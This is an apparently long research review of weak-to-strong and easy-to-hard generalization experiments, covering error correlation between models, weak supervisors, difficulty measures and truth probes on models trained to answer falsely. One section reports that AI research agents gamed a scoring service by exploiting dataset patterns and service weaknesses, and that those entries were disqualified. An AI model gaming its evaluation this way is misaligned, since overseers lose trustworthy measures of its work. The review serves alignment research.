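The bias can go the other way when the two models are about equally accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses, and compared their choices with trusted labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

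Suppose we score one such model against another's labels, and both are 92% accurate. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.6% of the comparisons, and the agreement score would be about 85%, almost 7 points below the model's true accuracy. With an error correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of the comparisons, so the model repeats about 60% of the mistakes in the labels. The agreement score is then 93.5%, which is 1.5 points too high.

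A developer could look for a grader that makes different mistakes, but it may be less accurate. The errors of leading models and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the open models were right on just 66% of the comparisons. Adding more graders may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

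Mistakes in the official answers may account for some of this overlap. If an official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right one will appear to share an error. This matters most for the best models, which make few other errors, so it could explain part of the trend among more capable models.

Forecasting avoids the problem because later events settle the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

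### Which kind of error do people make?

People make careless slips, which a model would have difficulty predicting, but they also hold misconceptions that lead them to repeat the same mistake. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on questions about everyday events. In one question, a bowl of soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". People often failed to choose "colder". People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when retested on some of the questions they had missed, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

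Many of the models had trouble with the same questions as people. But the strongest models that Studdiford and Lupyan discuss, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, were right 90% and 87% of the time, compared with 71% for people, and their results followed the human pattern less closely. A physics test that was not public when the models took it gave a similar result. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% and first-year physics students 62%. The three models in the study made errors mostly because they misread the drawings. A model that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option each time, whereas students' errors were more spread out.

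When models make mistakes, however, they are often the same ones people make. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave open models 3,202 four-option exam questions. When the models were wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on logic problems for which a psychological theory predicts a specific human fallacy. For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? It does not, because Sally could have a king in either case, but about 60% of people say yes. The predicted fallacies tended to make up a larger share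 of errors in more capable models, though the correlation across the 38 models was modest (0.36).

A model might also learn common false beliefs from its training text. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that language models were wrong about statements on autism 45% of the time, compared with 36% for people. For popular psychology, *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that people were wrong more often than language models.

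A model that answers correctly by default could still learn to imitate human errors. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, used a model to help write 60 questions based on 30 known misconceptions about Python. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 60 correctly. When prompted to answer as someone with a particular misconception, they gave the corresponding wrong answer 97% and 95% of the time. These models can evidently represent both the correct rule and the human error. Qwen3-coder, a smaller model specialized for programming, gave the prompted wrong answer only 45% of the time and often reverted to solving the problem.

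Models do much worse when nobody tells them what the misconception is. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), they identified the most popular wrong answer to reading-comprehension questions 54% of the time, compared with 35% by chance. The best model in *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) was right 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and most of the others did no better than chance. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), the most popular wrong answer among simulated students matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of the questions.

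None of these studies trained a model on people's mistaken answers, so we can't tell from them how often a model would copy such answers. But a supervisor with a misconception would supply many examples of the same mistake, and these could teach a model what Yeltekin and Bauer stated outright in their prompts. Human labels would then resemble the mixture that Burns and colleagues constructed, in which the student filtered out the random errors and kept the predictable ones. Using several labelers would remove many of the random errors, but not a misconception that most of the labelers share.

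The bias could therefore change direction between topics in the same test. If a supervisor makes careless mistakes in arithmetic but has a consistent misconception about physics, a model trained on the supervisor's labels may be better at arithmetic than its score indicates, and worse at physics.

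## What do experiments with a weak model as supervisor show?

Much of the evidence about learning from an unreliable supervisor comes from proxy tests in which a small language model takes the human's place.

### How the experiment works

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, set out the design in 2023. They take a set of questions with gold labels and divide it in half, keeping related questions together so that one half can't give away answers in the other. The experiment then has five steps:

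1. A small pretrained model trains on the gold labels of the first half. It becomes the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels the second half, mistakes included.
3. A much larger pretrained model, the student, trains on those labels and never sees the gold ones.
4. Another copy of the large model trains on gold labels, to show what it can do with good supervision.
5. The researchers score all three models on separate test questions, using gold labels.

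PGR summarizes the three scores. If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the gold-trained copy 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.6. PGR is informative only when the gap between the supervisor and the gold-trained copy is wide. If the supervisor scored 78%, a PGR of 0.6 would mean a gain of 1.2 points, and an error of one point in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5.

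Weak labels may teach the student new things as well as draw out what it already knows. Goel and colleagues point out that the supervisor may know things the student doesn't, and its labels can pass these on. The supervisor has also trained on the gold labels of the first half, so the student learns some of their content indirectly. People supervising a model on problems beyond their own ability would not have trained on gold labels for them.

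### Language tasks, chess and preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles and on the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two responses people will prefer.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. PGR rose with the size of both the student and the supervisor. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, the median PGR was about 25%, but the confidence loss raised it to nearly 80%.

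The confidence loss changes the student's training target from the supervisor's probability to a weighted average of that probability and the student's own current answer. The student's answer is first rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and its weight starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. At that weight, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's answer rounds to "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student then trains towards "yes" even though the supervisor gives "no" a higher probability.

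The method also uses the share of answers that are "yes", which might not be known for real hard problems. The researchers balanced their datasets so that half of the answers were "yes", and they set the cut-off for rounding so that half of the student's answers in each batch were "yes". This usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

A PGR of nearly 80% still left a large difference in ability. Burns and colleagues say GPT-4 trained in this way typically performed between its predecessors GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

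Chess puzzles, in which the students had to find the best first move, were harder. With the smallest supervisors, the PGR was close to zero. It could exceed 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student, but for any given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Training on labels from very weak supervisors made some large students solve fewer puzzles than they did without any fine-tuning. It helped to have each model label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labeled puzzles for the next. The same approach brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on the preference data.

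On the preference data, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the conversations, without the preference labels, raised this by 10 to 20 percentage points. This task is the most like the ordinary use of human feedback, and Burns and colleagues took the poor result as evidence that current methods will probably work badly for models more capable than people. But the gold labels for this task are human preferences, so a perfect score would show only that the student had learned to predict people's choices, not whether it could make better ones.

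The basic finding has held up with other models. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. Four of its 25 datasets were too easy to be informative, and PGR was positive on the other 21. Methods meant to improve on ordinary training were less reliable. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average benefit was small enough that chance could explain it. Having the student relabel its own training data didn't consistently help, and neither did removing labels that looked wrong given the student's internal activations. EleutherAI notes that the confidence loss also had little effect on models of about this size in the original experiments.

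*Trust Functions* (2026), a later method, instead trains a network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether each label is correct. The student then learns only from the labels the network rates as trustworthy. The paper describes the result as near-lossless. With a human supervisor, however, researchers would have no activations to read.

### Nine automated researchers

The largest reported improvement came from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising the PGR. Each copy could propose methods, train models and share findings with the others. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

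The agents worked on chat preferences, where a model chooses the better of two responses. The researchers also prepared a math task and a coding task, in which a model judges whether a solution is correct. Each task had separate training data for the supervisor and the student, and two test sets, one similar to the training data and one that differed in source or difficulty.

| Task | Training data and similar test | Different test |
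|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Math | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems, 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which means the student almost matched the copy trained on gold labels. The agents used 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

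One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, uses both the weak labels and the student's existing knowledge. It first measures which response the untrained student leans towards, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the responses. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example, and combines the supervisor's labels with the student's leanings by Bayes' rule.

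Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, while the supervisor chooses B on a kind of example where it is right 60% of the time. The probability that A is better becomes:

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

The method rejects the supervisor's label here. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time on such examples, the probability would be 0.31 and the method would keep the label. The student trains on these revised probabilities, and the method then uses the student's new predictions to revise them again.

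A high score on one task may reflect peculiarities of that task, so the researchers tried the agents' two best methods on the math and coding data, allowing changes only to numerical settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on coding. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

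The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it was the Bayesian one above, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested on that system. The untrained model's preferences between responses were too faint to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they measured these preferences too crudely, since they asked only for a one-letter choice and gave the model no chance to reason first.

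### What happens when researchers keep consulting the gold labels

The agents did not have the gold labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Some entries raised their scores by exploiting patterns in the datasets and weaknesses in the service. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Some of the tricks that relied on patterns in the math and coding data also worked on the test sets meant to differ from the training data.

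Even honest use of such a service weakens the test. Suppose 100 methods each have an 80% chance of getting any given question right. On a test of 1,000 questions, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the best will score about 83%. If the supervisor's accuracy is 70% and the gold-trained copy's is 85%, each method's true PGR is 0.67, but the winner's apparent PGR is about 0.88. If a researcher develops the winner further and repeats the process, each round will add more luck to the winning score.

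Burns and colleagues used gold test labels to decide when to stop training, before the student copied too many of the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, this raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over choosing the stopping point with weak labels. They call this use of gold labels cheating and do not count it as a valid method.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Limiting submissions suppressed the exploits only when the limit was around 10 over hundreds of hours of work. They recommend testing methods found in this way on entirely new datasets. Their own transfer results are therefore better evidence than the 0.97, but because numerical settings were tuned, even these results may have involved checking the gold labels more than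 once.

Repeated scoring also makes the experiment less like the situation it is meant to represent. The agents trained the student on weak labels but used scores against gold labels to decide which methods to keep. Developers couldn't do this for problems that are too hard for anyone to label. They could still use a method the agents found on another task, but its performance on new tasks would then matter more than its score on the original one.

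### Are a small model's errors too hard to copy?

Burns and colleagues identify two ways in which their experiments may make the problem look easier than it is. One, which they call imitation saliency, is that pretraining on human writing may prepare a model to copy human errors but not those of a much smaller model. The larger students may have copied fewer errors simply because those errors were hard to imitate.

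They tested this concern with the experiment in which every question included the supervisor's answer. Ordinary training recovered almost none of the performance gap, and the confidence loss, the best remedy in the study, did little better. Its average PGR fell from about 0.8 on the original tasks to 0.046, although it still helped on several tasks.

Human errors probably fall between these extremes. No one will write the supervisor's answer into every question, but a strong model can often work out what a person with a given misconception would say, as Yeltekin and Bauer found with programming questions. If people's errors are easier to predict than a small model's, the PGRs from these experiments are higher than human supervision would produce. Burns and colleagues suggested checking this directly by having third-grade children label data for a strong model and comparing the results with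 those from weak models.

### Has the student already read the answers?

The other difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4 learned from text that people wrote, including answers to many of the questions that a GPT-2-level supervisor gets wrong. One of the language tasks consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that similar ones appeared in the pretraining data. The data also included chess games between players rated at least 1800, well above beginner level. The weak labels may therefore only need to elicit knowledge that the student gained from human text, and knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to elicit.

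To answer this objection, the researchers ran an experiment with two DINO networks as students. These are image models trained on images alone, without category labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet labeled 40,000 ImageNet photographs, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on each DINO network's features to predict those labels. They then tested both classifiers on another 10,000 photographs.

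| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Same network trained on gold labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, so a student can surpass its supervisor without having read the answers. (The more accurate student has the lower PGR because it had more to gain from gold labels.) But the experiment addresses only part of the objection. People can recognize what is in these photographs, and AlexNet learned the categories from human labels. The students had to connect visual features they already had with categories people had already named. A model with superhuman knowledge might have to report something for which its supervisors have no category.

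In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how much the effect depends on pretraining. They used 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken from throughout each model's pretraining. They trained a linear classifier on each version's activations to judge which responses were more helpful or harmless, using labels from a model with about a billion parameters. The earliest versions did not outperform their supervisor. Performance improved as pretraining continued, then leveled off.

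The researchers also measured how well a linear classifier could read the correct answers from each version's activations. This measure predicted the student's success better than the model's pretraining loss did, and in one case it accounted for about 90% of the variation in performance.

Their mathematical analysis offers an explanation. It represents the true rule and the student as directions in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction makes almost no progress, even with gold labels, because noise in the training data swamps the little it has in common with the true rule. Pretraining can start the student close enough for training to pull it closer. The bound on its remaining squared distance from the true rule then tends towards:

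7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here δ is the size of each training step, G measures the noise in those steps, μ is the strength of the pull towards the true rule, and φ is an upper limit on how far the supervisor's errors can distort that pull. Smaller steps shrink the first term but not the second, so the bound stays above zero as long as the supervisor's errors distort training. Halving φ divides the second term by four.

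These results fit the idea that training on weak labels brings out what the student already learned in pretraining. They don't show whether the student learned general concepts or had read similar examples, since longer pretraining provides more of both. Researchers could test this by removing the relevant answers from the pretraining text and checking whether the student still surpasses its supervisor. The language-model experiments also covered only judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, for which the gold labels are people's opinions.

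### People as the weak supervisors

A better test of the analogy would use people as supervisors on a task they do badly but whose answers are known. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes such a task, which is to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, is more likely to be by the man. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so scoring the answers required no human judgment. Five annotators were right on about 60% of a 100-pair test sample. A Llama model trained on gold labels reached about 80%.

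When the model instead learned from people's labels, it failed to make full use of this ability. The 48 labels were only 53.8% accurate, barely better than a coin toss, and the researchers put them in the model's prompt as examples rather than fine-tuning the model on them. The result shows that a few very poor labels can keep a model from making full use of a superhuman ability. It doesn't show whether the model learned the annotators' errors or just learned too little from their correct answers.

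The same study compared human labels with labels the model generated itself. The model searched for a set of answers in which each was easy to predict from the others and none contradicted another. These labels raised its accuracy on the blog task to 79.7%, almost the same as gold labels. On a task of choosing the more helpful and harmless response, the model scored 68.0% with its own labels and 65.5% with labels from individual annotators. But the answer key for that task was a majority vote of four people, so the higher score shows better agreement with a group of people, not performance beyond human ability.

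A model's own labels can replace a supervisor's only if the model already has the relevant concept and can tell that it is the one people want. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. Its answers matched that person's preferences no better than chance. Even an unreliable supervisor can provide information about the goal that the model could not otherwise get.

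Pretraining leakage is possible in these experiments too, because the researchers could not inspect Llama's training data. They also trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 on new data that could not have been in its pretraining. On average it matched a version trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. But the scores came from a reward model based on Claude Opus 4, so they measure how highly another model rated each assistant. The blog task doesn't rely on a model for scoring, because its answers came from the bloggers. With several thousand human labels instead of 48, it could also show whether a student trained on people's mistakes learns to correct them.

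## What do experiments that train on easy problems and test on hard ones show?

The weak supervisors in the last section labeled every training problem and got some wrong. Developers could avoid those errors by training only on problems that people label reliably and hoping that what the model learns carries over to harder ones. To test whether it does, researchers take a dataset with gold labels and treat the hard problems as if nobody could label them. They train a model on the easy problems, then score it on the hard ones against the gold labels.

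### School science, trivia and arithmetic

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions. ARC contains school science questions. They took high-school and college questions in five science and mathematics subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems.

They compared three versions of the same model on the hard questions. One had easy examples to learn from, one had hard examples and one had none. From these they calculated the "supervision gap recovered" (SGR):

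SGR = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

An SGR of 100% means easy examples helped as much as hard ones. The main results come from Llama-2-70B, with eight or ten solved examples in its prompt.

| Dataset and difficulty measure | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
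| ARC, expert rating | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC, cognitive skill | Levels 1–2 | Levels 4–5 | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU, education level | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% ± 60 |

Every estimate is above 70%, but only the ARC figures for grade and cognitive skill are at all precise. The StrategyQA interval includes zero, so easy examples may not have helped there.

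A model can have a high SGR and still get many of the hard problems wrong. On MMLU questions of all difficulties, ten examples raised accuracy from 48% to 57%. Easy examples could recover nearly all of that 9-point gain, and the model would still get more than 40% of the questions wrong. Unlike PGR, SGR also leaves out the supervisor's accuracy, so it can't show whether the model did better on the hard problems than the people who labeled the easy ones would have.

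Hase and colleagues used trivially simple questions in the same format to check whether easy examples helped only by showing the model how to format its answers. Accuracy on the hard questions still depended on how difficult the examples were, so format could not be the whole explanation. They think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, about equally well at any level of difficulty.

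Recovery fell as the training questions became easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy data can still be the better choice when hard data is unreliable. On MMLU, when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy questions gave higher accuracy on hard questions than training on hard ones did.

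Pretraining leakage is a problem here too, because the researchers could not rule out that the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. One model, Qwen-72B, appeared to have been trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning.

### Competition mathematics

Sun and colleagues first compared models fine-tuned on solutions to the easy MATH problems (levels 1 to 3) with models fine-tuned on solutions to problems from all five levels. The largest difference was for a 34-billion-parameter model, which solved 32.2% of the 500 test problems after easy training and 35.4% after full training. With lower-quality solutions, the difference was less than one percentage point.

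Their main idea was that judging a solution may be easier than producing one. They trained an evaluator, a model that scores each step of a solution, on the easy problems only. A second model, the generator, wrote many solutions to each test problem. The researchers added up the evaluator's scores for all the solutions that reached the same final answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. This did better than a simple majority vote, especially on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5%.

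The researchers also used the evaluator's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the generator could train on hard problems without anyone supplying the answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 34.0% of the test problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels.

That comparison combines easy and hard problems. The reported percentages imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, so we can count the additional problems solved.

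| | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Hard problems solved (of 262) | Total (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 105 | 39 | 144 |
| After reinforcement learning | 128 | 42 | 170 |

Of the 26 additional problems, 23 were easy, so the reinforcement learning result is weak evidence of easy-to-hard generalization. The method did somewhat better from a different starting model, solving 41 more easy problems and 7 more hard ones. The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, so gold labels for hard problems influenced the result even though the model never trained on them.

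Sun and colleagues repeated the reranking experiment on programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 10.7% of interview-level problems when an evaluator trained on introductory problems chose the best of its 16 attempts at each. A model trained on all levels solved 5.0%, but with only one attempt per problem. Of the 100 competition problems, the first model solved 3 and the second solved 2.

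### Chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues found less generalization in chess, in an appendix to their study of weak supervisors. Each puzzle has an Elo rating, which rises when human players fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. The researchers trained models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a cutoff that ranged from 800 to 1300, then tested the models on puzzles rated 2000 or more.

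The training improved accuracy on the test set overall, often including puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, however, the models did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty here because they reflect a puzzle's whole sequence of moves, but the models had to find only the first.

For the language tasks in the same appendix, the researchers rated each question's difficulty by the smallest model that could answer it reliably, meaning that every larger model also answered it correctly. They then trained models on equal numbers of correctly labeled questions, with different limits on difficulty. Accuracy generally improved as the limit rose, although large models often did well after training on easy questions.

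When GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty instead, training on the easiest 30% or 50% worked very well. The paper warns that noise in the rankings may be responsible. If a ranking is unreliable, some hard questions end up in the easy training set and some easy ones in the hard test set, so the two sets differ less in difficulty.

### Difficult for whom?

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that earlier studies had this problem because they relied on human ideas of difficulty. They rated questions by the results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard, using a formula from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the model answers correctly with probability:

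1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit above it has a 73% chance. The researchers found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers. They then divided each of six datasets into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

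Training on one group of problems helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap widened, and accuracy sometimes fell below what the model had achieved before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest group improved on neighboring groups but did poorly from about the middle of the range upward. The general pattern held for seven models from two families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

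Human measures of difficulty generally correlated weakly with these ratings. The correlation between a problem's rating and its number of reasoning steps was −0.08 on MATH and 0.49 on GSM8K, one of the highest in the study. Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated generalization, because many questions that people find hard are easy for models.

For a human supervisor, though, the relevant measure of difficulty is how hard people find a problem. People can't reliably label the problems they find hard, and a model for which those problems are easy may be able to help. Kordi and colleagues do show that success on these problems shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model can handle problems that are hard for models as well. Many of the problems people most want solved are probably hard for both.

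Their training method may also explain part of the disagreement. They fully fine-tuned instruction-tuned models, using only about 75 examples for the smallest dataset. On ARC, training on any group produced almost no gain on the others, including those of similar difficulty. This suggests that the models had little left to learn from ARC, in which case it is a poor test of how well training generalizes across difficulty levels.

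Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, returned to the division between levels 1–3 and levels 4–5 of MATH, this time with small Qwen2.5 models and reinforcement learning. Training on easy problems alone was at least as good as training on everything, within a tenth of a point:

| Model size | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 21.5% | 18.7% |
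| 1.5 billion parameters | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model also did better on the hard problems when it had never trained on them. It solved 14.9% of level 5 problems after training only on easy problems and 12.5% after training on the full set.

These numbers would give an SGR of 100% or more, but probably because the hard problems were useless as training data. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem and learns by comparing the better ones with the worse ones. If all of them are wrong, it has no success to learn from. Yadav and colleagues think this happened often with the hard problems, and they expect the result to reverse for models with 70 billion parameters or more. A model can therefore recover the whole gap either because training on easy problems worked very well or because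 the training on hard problems used for comparison worked very badly.

Problems can also differ in form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that Qwen models trained on simpler planning problems improved on more complex ones with every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning. When the test presented the same procedures in a different representation, the gain was close to zero or negative. An unsolved research problem may be both harder than anything in the training set and unfamiliar in form.

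### Finding the truth when the model answers falsely

In all these experiments the models answered as correctly as they could, so a low score meant they lacked the ability. The "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues answer correctly for Alice and follow a false rule for Bob, which separates a model's knowledge from its output. Bob's rules are meant to resemble human mistakes. For example, he thinks that a region's largest city is its capital, and that a book review is positive if it contains any positive words.

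The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models. They defined the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. In the most demanding test, they trained probes only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then applied them to hard questions with Bob in the prompt. To succeed, a probe had to work on harder problems and be unaffected by the false answer the model was about to give.

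They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because they knew Bob's rules, they could calculate what each kind of probe would score on the hard questions. A probe trained to follow Bob averaged 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87. The best of their probes reached 0.79, which is 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. Without the increase in difficulty, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

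Results for individual datasets varied widely around the average. The same method recovered 92% of the gap for judging the tone of reviews, 81% for addition, 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. For two datasets the percentage was meaningless because the models had barely learned Bob's errors, leaving almost no gap to recover.

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and the probe's success also depended on which layer it used. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe performed nearly as well on the easy training questions as the best probe did. This rule requires no labels for hard questions, but they adopted it partly because they had used gold labels to find that middle layers generalized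 better.

They also tried to detect untrustworthy model answers. Using only Alice's easy questions, they recorded the normal pattern of probe scores across the layers, then flagged questions whose scores departed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a warning could be useful even when nobody knows the correct answer.

These models were trained on correct answers whenever Alice was in the prompt, which directly encouraged them to represent the truth alongside Bob's errors. Nobody could train a model this way on problems beyond human ability. The model would have to work out the truth for some other reason, and might represent it less clearly or not at all.

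In a later study, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) got less encouraging results with truth probes. They trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to statements that require more steps, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Both sets of statements draw on the same kind of knowledge about where cities are, so the added difficulty comes from combining facts. The probes became much less reliable once a statement required even a few such steps.

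In some early layers, the probes separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly but got negated statements backwards. They rated "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, presumably because they had learned to detect whether a statement matched familiar facts and ignored the "not". Testing the probes only on easy statements like those in their training set would have missed this error. Probes on the middle layers did not have this problem. Asking the model to judge whether each statement was correct also improved generalization to other factual statements.

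### Distractions, unbalanced data and questions without answers

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual datasets are too convenient because correctness is often the most prominent difference between the examples, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these conveniences and tested methods that train on easy problems, methods that use no labels, and combinations of the two. For the easy-to-hard method, they trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and tested it on hard tasks that included judging solutions to GSM8K problems.

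The first experiment added an irrelevant feature to one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the feature was a mention in the prompt that a character agreed with that solution. They usually lost less than 5 points when it was extra punctuation and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. The researchers think the size of the loss depends on how prominent the feature is to the model.

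The same thing happened with political comments from a fact-checking website. Each comment had two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched that label more closely. The answers still followed political leaning when the prompt asked about factual correctness, except those from a group of methods that combined many unsupervised probes.

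This matters for testing because a prominent feature can coincide with the truth on easy problems. If most of the confident claims in a training set are true, a probe for confidence will look like a probe for truth until someone tests it on confident claims that are false.

Unbalanced data mostly affects methods that learn from the unlabeled hard examples. Canavan and colleagues tried to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. The easy-to-hard probe avoided this problem because it learned from number comparisons and never used the unbalanced set. It was the only method to score above 0.75 AUROC, reaching 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but it scored only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

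The last dataset mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low ones and opinions something in between. Several methods ranked the solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. To test whether the methods were also less confident about the opinions, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. This share was below 60% for every method. It would be about 50% for a method that was equally confident about both, and close to 100% for one that gave every opinion the same middling score.

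A developer who checked only the mathematics would conclude that such a method worked, and would then get equally confident verdicts on questions nobody can answer. The researchers acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic and that the obvious difference between the two kinds of statement caused some methods to err. They also didn't test fine-tuning, so their results apply more directly to probes than to the models Sun and colleagues trained. Combining methods sometimes helped, but no method was reliable across all three challenges.

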